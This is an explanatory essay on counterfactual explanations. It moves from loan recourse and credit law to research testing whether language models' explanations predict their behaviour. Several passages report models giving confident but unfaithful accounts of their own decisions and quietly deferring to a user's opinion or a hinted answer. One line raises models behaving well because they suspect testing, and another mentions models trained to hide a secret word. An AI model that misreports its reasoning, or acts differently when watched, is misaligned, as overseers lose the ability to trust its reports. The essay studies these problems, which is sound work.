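Suppose the applicant with 13 points learns that $10,000 more income would have secured the loan, and takes a new job that pays $60,000. Changing jobs resets years in the job to zero, so the new score is 2 × 6 + 0 = 12, and the lender refuses again. The counterfactual was valid, but it described someone with an income of $60,000 and 3 years in the job, and the applicant had no quick way to reach both.

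| What the applicant does | Income | Years in the job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50,000 | 3 | 13 | refused |
| Takes the new job | $60,000 | 0 | 12 | refused |
| Takes the new job and stays 3 years | $60,000 | 3 | 15 | approved |
| Waits a year and gets a $5,000 raise | $55,000 | 4 | 15 | approved |

The last row shows the quickest way to get the loan, although the raise is only half the size given in the explanation. Barocas and colleagues use a similar pair of cases to show that a feature is not an action. "Increase your income" could mean changing jobs, asking for a raise or working more hours, and each affects the other features differently. An explanation that mentions only income also gives the applicant no reason to keep their years in the job.

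### Restricting the search to possible changes

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features that they can act on. Their method solves

minimise over a:  cost(a; x)  subject to  f(x + a) = approve  and  a in A(x)

Here x describes the person, a is a set of changes, and A(x) contains only the changes open to that person. Age can't change, a doctorate can be gained but not lost, and the number of credit cards must stay a whole number. For linear models, the method either finds the easiest change or proves that none exists. Without that proof, a search that finds nothing may have missed a feasible change.

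Ustun and colleagues used the method to compare versions of a credit model trained on 30,000 people. The versions made about the same number of errors, but some left people with no way to get credit because they used a feature that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted on a loan. A lender could restore recourse by recording only recent defaults.

Another test compared a model trained on people of all ages with one trained only on people aged 35 and over. To get a favourable decision, the median young adult had to move at least one feature by 14 percentiles with the first model and by 66 with the second.

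A change that a person can make may still be bad advice. One set of changes for a 28-year-old applicant included one more payment 60 to 89 days late. Another applicant, who had asked for $7,432 over 36 months, could have borrowed $912 over 7 months if they also got a telephone. Those changes would reverse the decision, but the smaller loan would hardly meet the applicant's need.

The method also treats each feature as separate, so it would not account for the new job's effect on years of employment. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that people may follow the advice and still fail because they unknowingly change a feature the advice did not cover. They suggest listing the features that must stay the same, or recommending changes large enough to leave a margin.

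### Following the side effects of an action

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) instead includes the side effects in the calculation. In its example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000.

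But a higher salary usually leads to higher savings. Suppose people save 30% of their salary, plus an amount U that differs from person to person:

savings = 0.3 × salary + U

The effect of a raise then takes three steps to calculate:

1. Work out U from the applicant's present situation. It is $25,000 − $22,500 = $2,500.
2. Set the salary to its new value, such as $85,000.
3. Recalculate the savings with the same U. They come to $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000.

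The total is now $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, so the applicant needs a raise of only $10,000, not $25,000. Side effects can also make advice fail. If a farming team moves a rice field uphill because a model predicts a better yield there, the field will also be colder, which may cancel the gain. Karimi and colleagues proved that, in general, changing only the features named in a counterfactual is guaranteed to work only if those features don't affect any others.

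Changing jobs affects both income and years of employment, but higher income doesn't itself reduce those years, so the causal model has to include the change of job. A model with only income and years would treat a raise and a new job as the same action.

Someone also has to know the causal equations. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, proved that without the true equations, no amount or type of data can in general guarantee recourse when an action has side effects. Suppose half of all people save regularly, whether their salary is low or high. The same people might save at either salary, or a raise might make every saver stop and everyone else start. Even a randomised experiment could not distinguish these cases, because half of each salary group would save in both. But an applicant who saves now, and needs to keep saving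 to get the loan, would benefit from a raise only in the first case. Beckers's objection to reusing random draws had the same basis, since samplers with identical probabilities can give different counterfactual answers.

Karimi and colleagues therefore look for actions that will probably work. One of their methods averages over many plausible equations and accepts an action only if

E[h] ≥ 0.5 + γ · SD[h]

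Here h is the model's score after the action, and the lender approves scores of at least 0.5. E[h] and SD[h] are the average and standard deviation of that score across the possible outcomes, and γ sets how cautious the advice is. If γ is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the average score must reach 0.6. The other method estimates an action's average effect on similar people, without assuming a form for the equations. Both methods still require knowing which features affect which. In tests on simulated and partly simulated loan data, advice that relied on a single estimate of the equations often failed or required larger changes than necessary.

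### How many refused applicants can act

Many American lenders explain refusals by listing the features with the largest importance weights. They often calculate these with SHAP, or with LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour near one input. Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, tested whether people could get a loan by changing the listed features. Their responsiveness score for feature j is

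μⱼ = (possible changes to j that lead to approval) / (all possible changes to j)

The changes include any known side effects. Suppose the applicant with 13 points could wait 1, 2, 3 or 4 more years, or get a raise of $2,500, $5,000, $7,500 or $10,000, with no side effects. Three of the four waits lead to approval but only one of the four raises does, so the scores are 0.75 for years and 0.25 for income, even though the nearest counterfactual was a raise. The scores depend on which changes count as possible. If raises could go up to $20,000 in the same steps, income would score 5/8, or about 0.63.

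Cheon and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on the HELOC credit data. Of the applicants it refused, 41.0% could get approval by changing one feature, 36.8% had to change two or more together, and 22.2% would be refused whatever they changed. Standard explanations from LIME and SHAP listed four features each, but 92.7% of LIME's and 77.3% of SHAP's included none that could change the decision alone.

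These failure rates include the 59.0% of applicants for whom no single feature would have worked. The last column of the table excludes those applicants.

| How the method chooses features | Explanations with at least one responsive feature | As a share of applicants who had one |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 7.3% | 18% |
| LIME, only features that people can change | 23.2% | 57% |
| SHAP | 22.7% | 55% |
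| SHAP, only features that people can change | 29.7% | 72% |

SHAP's explanations included a useful feature for just over half of the people they could have helped. They did much worse on a smaller German credit dataset, where 74.2% of refused applicants could succeed by changing one feature, but the explanations never included such a feature.

Explanations that use responsiveness scores are designed to list only features that can change the decision on their own. People who need to change two features together get no explanation, although an ordinary counterfactual could tell them what to do. The method does identify applicants whom the lender would refuse whatever they did, and for whom following any advice would be wasted effort.

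Even a responsive feature may have to change by a precise amount. In another data set, one applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66% or 50%, but not at 55%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of $4,100, could get a loan only by earning at least $581 less. Barocas and colleagues had thought it unrealistic that a real credit model would learn, or be allowed to learn, to reward lower income. No bank was using Cheon and colleagues' model, but they trained it with a common method on widely used data.

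### Advice or understanding

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh use the term "recourse-first" for the view that explanations people can act on are ethically preferable to others. They discuss Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's defence of recourse, which argues that people need to make long-term plans. Someone who knows how to reverse a refusal can plan for a home or a career and is less vulnerable to the institutions that decide. Advice can also take account of what each person is willing to do.

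Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that explanations should put understanding first. In their example, a bank tells a rejected 65-year-old applicant about debt and income but not about age. They object that this makes the refusal seem like the applicant's responsibility, even if the fault lies with the model or with wider injustice. Such advice can also contain judgements about how people should live, for example by counting donations to a church as "non-essential" spending to cut.

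Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also compare the search for suitable advice to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result. A bank with thousands of possible counterfactuals can pick one that hides a bias. They accept that this risk affects all counterfactual explanations, but consider it greater when the bank can reject counterfactuals as infeasible.

On this view, an explanation should identify the main factors behind the decision, even if nobody can change them. "If you had been ten years younger" is useless as advice but may be the best explanation. Such an explanation can also help with planning, because it shows that an option is unavailable.

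Ustun and colleagues, who advocate recourse, state that the actions they find do not reflect the principal reasons for a prediction. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh offer principles but no method for finding the main factors. One of their suggestions is to look for features that matter consistently across many people, but this could miss a feature that decided one applicant's case and rarely affects anyone else.

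The two aims, understanding and advice, conflict mostly when the lender gives a single explanation. The lender could state both what counted most against the applicant and what change would be enough. If it can give only one, the case for understanding is stronger when the rule may be unfair, because good advice can lead people to adapt to a rule they should contest. Recourse methods can also help applicants understand the decision, since a proof that no feasible change would work shows them that the refusal depends on something beyond their control.

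### What the lender would have to know

Good advice depends on facts that the lender doesn't have, such as the job offer and the expected raise in the loan example. Barocas and colleagues add that someone's willingness to change jobs may depend on their health, a new baby, an ageing relative or plans to study. Timing also matters. If getting a raise would take six months of gruelling work, and staying in the job for six more months would also be enough to get the loan, the applicant might as well wait.

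A lender could collect all this information, but Barocas and colleagues point out that privacy is part of the autonomy that explanations are supposed to protect. If lenders read people's social media, people might choose their friends with their credit in mind. Clients also tell lawyers private things to get better advice, but lawyers have a duty to act in their clients' interests and lenders do not.

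A tool that lets applicants try out changes would avoid much of this. The applicant could enter $60,000 and zero years, see the refusal, and turn down the new job without telling the lender why they asked. But such a tool also makes the model easier to copy.

### What the law requires

American credit law requires a lender that refuses credit to disclose the principal reasons it actually used, but not to give advice. In practice, lenders give no more than four reasons. Barocas and colleagues describe two methods that the official interpretation of the rules suggests for finding them. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, either for all applicants or for those who scored at or just above the passing mark.

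These methods can give different reasons. The applicant with 13 points has 10 for income and 3 for years in the job. The five earlier applicants averaged 15.6 points for income and 4 for years in the job, so the first method gives income as the reason. If the applicants who barely passed had averaged $45,000 (9 points) and 6 years (6 points), the second method would give years in the job. Neither method searches for a change that would reverse the decision.

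European data protection law comes closer to counterfactual explanations. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in February 2025 that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell the person how far a variation in their personal data would have led to a different result. That describes a counterfactual, but the variation need not be one the person could bring about.

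Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that seriously affects someone. Goethals and colleagues report that the organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. They expect this to include why the system's output for that person had a particular undesirable characteristic.

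The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In July 2026, the *National Law Review* reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" that an amending law had moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties for these systems, so its date may not have moved. But it covers only high-risk systems, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on it before the later dates.

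### Who can change a prompt

A developer can reword a prompt in seconds, while a loan applicant has to change something in their life to change their application. Because the developer can edit the input directly, much of the gap between features and actions disappears for them, though other people have far less control over the prompt.

Suppose a recruiter asks a chatbot to assess a job candidate. The software adds the developer's standing instructions, a hiring policy that it retrieves from the company's files, the candidate's CV and a reference from a former employer. In a typical set-up, control over the prompt might look like this:

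| Part of the prompt | Developer | Recruiter | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | can rewrite them | may not see them | can't see them |
| Retrieved hiring policy | can change which documents the software retrieves | may not see it | can't see it |
| Recruiter's question | can add to it automatically | can rewrite it | can't see it |
| CV | can hide parts of it | can leave parts out | can reword it but can't change past events |
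| Reference | can hide parts of it | can leave parts out | may never see it |

A counterfactual about the hiring policy could be very useful to the developer but give the candidate no usable advice. If disclosed, it might still help the candidate contest the decision. The subject of a news article that a chatbot summarises usually has even less control over the input, because they wrote none of it.

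Some systems also add stored information about the user or earlier conversations. Goethals and colleagues suggest searching this material for explanations, which could reveal influences that the user has forgotten or never knew about.

Prompt edits can have side effects too. If a user replaces "Netanyahu" with "the Israeli prime minister" in a question, the software may retrieve different articles. A test that changes the name but keeps the original articles would then give the wrong prediction, just as the income counterfactual did for the applicant who changed jobs. The test should run the whole system again, including retrieval. A developer who deletes a standing instruction to correct one answer also changes the prompt for every other user, and should test the new version on their questions too.

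### Explaining an output and repairing it

Goethals and colleagues distinguish identifying what in a prompt led to an output from deciding what to do about it. In their dog-story example, the word "horrible" explains the negative stories, but someone who wanted a horrible story would not consider a cheerful one an improvement. Deleting the word changes the output by giving up what the person asked for, as the offer of $912 does.

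The edit that explains an output can differ from the edit that repairs it. Masking "Netanyahu" in a headline can show that the name matters, but nobody would publish a headline with a missing word. To repair the output, Goethals and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, which made right-leaning articles less common.

Synonyms help only with the prompts that someone rewrites. The model is unchanged, so the next user who types the original name will get the same tendency. That may be good enough for a company that writes all of its own prompts, but not for a public chatbot, whose users choose their own words.

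The same is true when the output affects a person. Suppose a model rates CVs lower if they mention "maternity leave", but not if they say "career break" instead. Advising candidates to use the second phrase would help those who hear the advice, but the model would still penalise anyone who writes "maternity leave". The advice would also make candidates responsible for working around the developer's mistake. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh make the same objection to recourse in lending.

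A developer has other options, such as retraining the model or adding a filter that checks its outputs. Goethals and colleagues see explanations as a way to decide where to direct such work. To check whether retraining removed the tendency, the developer would need to test the model again on the original CVs, and also on CVs that describe the same leave in words absent from the retraining data.

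## Testing whether counterfactuals predict what a language model does

Suppose someone claims that a chatbot rated a CV lower because it mentioned maternity leave. Nobody can observe the true cause directly in the model, but anyone who can use the chatbot can test the claim's predictions. Deleting the phrase should raise the rating, and adding it to a similar CV should lower that CV's rating.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues turned this idea into a test in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). It measures counterfactual simulatability, the degree to which an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour on changed inputs. A good explanation has to be precise, so that these predictions are right, and general, so that it allows predictions for inputs other than the original. For example, the explanation "The CV was weak" rarely leads to a wrong prediction, because it allows almost no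 predictions about other CVs.

People can often guess the new answer without the explanation, so a correct prediction doesn't show that the explanation helped. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore describes a two-phase protocol. The predictor, a person or another model, first gets the original input, the original answer and the changed input, and predicts the new answer. It then predicts again with the explanation, and only the improvement is credited to the explanation.

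The changed input also has to stay close to the original. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example from Chen and colleagues in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and gives the explanation that the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. This explanation is little help in predicting how the model will answer whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, because that depends on the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

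### Explanations found by experiment

The most direct way to get an explanation that predicts behaviour is to run the experiments first. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system for this called CHIVE. PCE-1 needs a user to name a property such as toxicity, whereas CHIVE looks for surprising behaviour by itself. It has four steps:

1. **Sampling.** The language model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
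2. **Screening.** A second model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response.
3. **Investigation.** Opus runs 5 to 15 experiments. Each one edits the prompt and draws a new batch of responses, and another model answers the yes-or-no question for every response.
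4. **Verification.** A judge model rates from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the explanation. For the data in the main tests, CHIVE keeps investigations with an average rating of at least 8.

The yes-or-no question never changes during an investigation, so the results of all its experiments can be compared. One investigation costs about $1 to $2 in Opus fees.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. With the values 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When Opus renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses.

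Karvonen and colleagues build a test from such experiments by writing claims, each stating that a certain edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out claims where the change fell in between. The table applies this rule to the randomNum experiments.

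| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range | Change in points | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | | |
| Rename both parameters "a" and "b" | 3% | 83 | true |
| Rename only "min" | 7% | 80 | true |
| Rename only "max" | 17% | 70 | true |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% | 30 | left out |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs | 43% | 43 | left out |
| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% | 13 | false |
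| Remove the surrounding code | 93% | 7 | false |

The gap between 15 and 50 points allows for sampling error. If an edit's true effect is exactly 30 points, its measured effect would fall below a single cut-off at 30 about half the time. If such an edit lowers the rate from 50% to 20%, the measured change will be 15 points or less only about one time in ten.

Renaming both parameters is valid but not irreducible, because renaming either one is enough. The mistake depends on "max" and "min" appearing together, as Opus noted in its report. The report is less reliable on the request to find bugs, which halved the error rate. Opus counted that experiment as evidence against the idea that Gemma was avoiding criticism to seem helpful. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong, so they score predictions only against the measured results.

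### Behaviour that the filters leave out

Claims must pass three more filters to enter the main test. First, a judge model removes claims whose explanation is vague, such as one that links a character's name to a loose combination of story elements. An agent then repeats each edit from a short description, and the claim stays only if the result is the same. The last filter removes claims whose edits changed several things at once. For Gemma, the number of claims fell from 4,433 to 1,294, mostly because of the first filter and a step that balanced true and false claims.

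These filters exclude unstable behaviour, such as when small changes to a prompt turn a story's heroine from Sarah into Anna for no apparent reason. Karvonen and colleagues argue that no explanation a reader can currently put into words would predict such effects. That is a fair reason to leave them out of a test of explanations, but the comparisons with baseline edits suggest that a language model may often react this way. The results therefore apply only to behaviour that has a clear cause.

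They also apply only to common behaviour. A prompt that leads to toxic text 6 times in 100, like several that Goethals and colleagues explained, would fail CHIVE's 30% requirement. Even if a behaviour that occurs in 40% of responses disappeared completely, the claim wouldn't count as true, because the rate would have fallen by only 40 points.

### Tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test three tools that turn a model's activations into something people can read. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder writes a sentence or two describing the activations at one token. A sparse autoencoder breaks them into a short list of labelled features.

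A predictor model read the conversation and one claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It did this with each tool and without any tool. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Information for the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
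|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of them made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same for a second model under study, for other settings of the tools, and for the claims before filtering.

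The tools did affect the predictions. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus more often predicted that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true claims.

In one conversation, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user hadn't mentioned. The name was the default value for a different tool in the prompt, and replacing that default stopped the behaviour. Opus predicted this correctly from the conversation alone. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus switched to a wrong prediction after reading them.

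The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but a judge model found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. Similar tools had done well in earlier studies, in which researchers trained a model to hide a secret word or an odd habit. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such training leaves concepts in the activations that appear nowhere in the prompt. In an ordinary conversation, by contrast, the cause is one of many parts of the prompt.

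The tools could only read activations, because changing them would come close to running the experiment. The predictions have no direct use, since anyone who can query the model can make the edit and see the result. The test is a proxy for questions that no clean edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected that someone was testing it. Failure on the easier questions is a bad sign for the harder ones, though the tools may work better on some of them.

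### Counterfactuals that a model writes itself

Asking the model for an explanation would be easier, but its explanation may be wrong even when it sounds reasonable. Karvonen and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first on the list, Qwen chose it in all 30 runs and referred to the show's popularity in its reasoning. When the show was last, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 runs.

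A counterfactual that a model generates itself is easier to check than a general account of its behavior. The model answers a question, then tries to rewrite the input so that its answer would change. A tester gives the new input to the same model in a separate conversation and sees whether the answer changes. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy introduced this test in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) and found that the results depended heavily on the model and the task.

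It is much harder to check whether the rewritten input is minimal, because that requires knowing the nearest input that gets the other answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, solved this by using small sets of possible inputs. In one dataset, each person was described by an age from 17 to 96 and one of 24 levels of education, and the model predicted whether they earned over $50,000. There were only 1,920 combinations, so the researchers could run the model on every one and map its whole decision boundary. They did the same for house prices and heart disease, with four features each.

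They measured how far a valid counterfactual overshoots the boundary by its excess distance:

ED = d(z, z′) − d(z, z*)

Here z is the original input, z′ is the model's counterfactual and z* is the nearest input that changes the answer. The distance d is the average change across features, with each change divided by that feature's range. Suppose a model predicts a high income for graduates aged 30 or over, and gives an age of 45 as its counterfactual for a 26-year-old graduate. This counterfactual is valid, but it changes the age by 15 years more than necessary. With two features and an age range of 79 years, the excess distance is (15/79)/2, or about 0.095.

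Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. When the researchers asked only for a counterfactual, an average of 97% of the answers for the income data were valid. o3's counterfactuals were always valid on all three datasets, but their average excess distances were 0.16 for income (equivalent to about 25 years of age), 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When o3 had to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, which is nearly certain to work but reveals almost nothing about where the boundary is.

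The researchers then asked for the smallest change that would work, and explained how they would measure it. Average validity on the income data fell from 97% to 36%. o3's validity was only about 40%, although its valid counterfactuals now overshot by 0.01 to 0.02 on average. Part of that precision comes from selection, because a small edit succeeds only if the original input is already near the boundary. Across all models and datasets, the share of counterfactuals that were exactly minimal rose from 2.9% to 14.9%.

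### Why small edits fail

One possible reason for these failures is that the boundary moves from run to run, so an edit that fails in one run would work in another. To check this, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues worded the income question in 50 ways and had Llama 3.3 70B answer all of them at temperature 1. Of the edits that originally failed, 91.4% failed under all 50 wordings. The boundary was blurred only in a narrow band, so chance explains few of the failures. However, the check covers only one model and the simplest dataset.

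The models might also have been bad at calculating distances. When they had to choose the nearest of four houses, the models without reasoning were right 58% to 72% of the time. The reasoning models were right at least 98% of the time, but they also failed to find small edits that worked.

A third explanation is that the models were not predicting their own answers. In 30 samples of its reasoning, the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 compared distances correctly but wrote about the boundary as if it belonged to another model. Telling it to predict its own answer for each candidate raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues note that ordinary training never rewards a model for correctly predicting its answer in a different conversation.

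### Leaving the first answer in the conversation

Running the final check in a separate conversation matters a great deal. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, ran it both in a new conversation and in the original one, where the model could still see its first answer and the request for a counterfactual.

In one case, Llama 3.1 70B solved a word problem about the weight of a parcel, then had to change the problem so that its own answer would be 25. It changed one number, which made the correct answer 22. When given the changed problem in a new conversation, it answered 26.

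On problems like this one, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model hit the target 0% of the time in a new conversation and 86% of the time in the original one. Gemma 2 27B hit it 6% and 85% of the time. Since the problems were the same, the models had probably picked up the target from the conversation. Seeing the earlier conversation can also lower validity. On film reviews, it reduced a DeepSeek reasoning model's validity from 92% to 54%. In either case, the check no longer measures how the model responds to the changed input alone.

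### Larger models and easier edits

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, report more encouraging results. They asked ten Llama and Qwen models to edit film reviews just enough to flip the predicted sentiment, and pairs of sentences just enough to change the predicted relation between them. Larger models succeeded more often, with the share of valid counterfactuals rising by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. The edited texts mostly stayed close to the originals.

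The three studies set different tasks and measured closeness differently.

| Study | Task | Model sizes | Required answer | Measure of closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne, Kearns and colleagues | Predictions from two to four features | 27 billion weights and up, where known | The other class | Distance beyond the nearest valid input |
| Dehghanighobadi and colleagues | Decisions, sentiment, sentence pairs and arithmetic | 7 to 70 billion | A particular class or number | Amount of text changed |
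| Kalyvas and colleagues | Film reviews and sentence pairs | 1 to over 70 billion | The other class | Similarity of text and meaning |

A small edit can move a text far past a classifier's decision boundary. Changing "a good film" to "a terrible film" replaces one word, but "a mediocre film" might have been enough. Measured by the amount of text changed, both edits are equally close to the original. Kalyvas and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't show whether an edit is the smallest possible. Their models could cross the boundary by a wide margin and still score well, which is the overshooting that Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found with numbers. With a number such as an age, no tiny edit is sure to change the classification the way "terrible" does in a review.

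The range of model sizes matters too, because validity can't exceed 100% and a steady rise must eventually flatten. Going from 1 billion to 70 billion weights is about six doublings, so a rise of 12 points per doubling would add over 70 points. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, who tested only fairly capable models, found no clear relation between general ability and success. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models did better, but their figures mostly show the opposite. With the simpler of their two prompts, the larger model in a family had higher validity in 12 of 18 comparisons and lower validity in 5.

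Prompts can also make counterfactuals look better than they are. When Kalyvas and colleagues had the models name the key evidence before editing it, the edits became smaller and overlapped more with the passages that people had marked as important, but fewer of them changed the model's answer.

The answer in each of these tasks is either a single number or one of a few options. Testing free text would require choosing a property and a threshold, then running each rewritten prompt many times. A model that can't identify which age would change its prediction may do no better at identifying which words in a prompt would make its stories less gloomy, but these studies did not test that.

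### Explanations from newer models

The 2026 study by Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested 18 models, including more recent ones such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model explained its answers in ordinary prose instead of writing counterfactuals, and five other models used the explanations to predict its answers to similar questions. The researchers took the pairs of similar questions from real data, such as the records of two patients who differed in at most two features, and tested each model on 7,000 pairs.

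They report the normalised simulatability gain, the share of the possible improvement that an explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

The gain is the share of prediction errors that explanations remove, so raising accuracy from 70% to 80% is a gain of 33%. Gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 more correct predictions per 100. They rose steadily with size among the Qwen models but showed no clear trend among the commercial ones. This fits the results for self-generated counterfactuals, where size mattered most among small models.

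Explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Opus 4.5. In one dilemma, four men would die if a car continued straight, and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

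Each model answered each question only once. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to treating single runs as definitive, because both the answers and the explanations can change between runs. GPT-5.2's reversal could in principle be due to chance, although Opus 4.5 did much the same on that dilemma. This variation affects averages over thousands of questions less than it affects individual examples.

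On CHIVE's claims, by contrast, explanations from untrained models did not help predictors. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks may explain the difference. A patient's record has a handful of features, any of which the explanation can mention, whereas a model's behaviour in a long conversation has many possible causes. CHIVE also selects behaviour that is surprising.

### Training models to predict themselves

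If models are poor at predicting themselves because nothing in their training rewards it, CHIVE's experiments could supply the missing training signal. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models, one on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour and the other on about 40,000. Each example contains one of the model's own conversations and a yes-or-no question for it to answer, such as whether renaming the parameters would have changed its description of randomNum.

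On new claims, both models improved substantially and came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations. Opus had run the experiments for the smaller model, so that model might just have learned to copy Opus's judgement. But the larger model, with 397 billion weights, had run the experiments on itself and still improved.

The researchers also tried a task that the training did not cover. They added a hint to a prompt, such as the user's opinion about who was to blame in a dispute or a professor's supposed answer to an exam question. They then asked the model whether removing the hint would change its answer. The table shows how often each model said yes when the hint had affected its answer and when it had not.

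| Model and hint | Before training (mattered, did not) | After training (mattered, did not) | Opus 4.8 (mattered, did not) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100%, 100% | 82%, 9% | 67%, 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam answer | 99%, 99% | 83%, 53% | 75%, 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0%, 0% | 11%, 0% | 32%, 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam answer | 19%, 1% | 45%, 1% | 62%, 3% |

Before training, the small model nearly always answered yes and the large one nearly always answered no. Training helped both, but the large model still missed 89% of the cases in which the user's opinion had changed its answer. Its probabilities ranked the cases better than its yes-or-no answers suggest.

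Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. When the small model was asked after this training why it had sided with the user, it cited the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where that opinion had affected its answer and in 82% of the cases where it had not. On CHIVE's own claims, the new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

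Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model's access to its own internal state helps it predict itself better than another model can. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on identical data about Qwen, then did the same with data about Llama. In both cases, the other model predicted as well as the model itself. Mayne, Kang and colleagues had found signs of a self-prediction advantage, since a model's own explanations helped predictors more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or may appear only with more training data when the behaviour is so varied.

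### Explanations that follow a change in behaviour

Training a model to explain its behaviour can also change that behaviour, so the training labels, which describe the model as it was before, may become outdated. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that the explanations can still match the new behaviour.

They asked models how their answers would change without a particular part of the prompt. In one task, that part was a hint such as "Hint: A" in an exam question. Training minimised

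−log p(e | q) + λ · KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))

averaged over many examples. The first term rewards the model for giving the correct explanation e to the question q. The second penalises it for moving away from the original model's probabilities p₀ for the answer y to an ordinary prompt x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Even with the penalty, the behaviour shifted a little. For example, the original model might answer A with the hint and B without it, so the case is labelled as one where the answer would change. After training, the model might answer B both times. If it has only memorised the training labels, it will still predict that removing the hint would change its answer. In cases where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, Qwen3-8B's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time in the exam task, 82% for judging people's conduct and 63% for refusing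 requests. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the original model better than the trained one.

Guo and colleagues think this happens when the labels stay close enough to what the model currently does. In a test where some labels were deliberately wrong, the effect appeared when at least 70% were right but not when 60% were. But it also appeared when all the labels came from Llama, which agreed with Qwen's own labels in only 53% of cases, so the threshold probably depends on the kind of error. An experiment with different learning rates gave further evidence that agreement is not the only factor.

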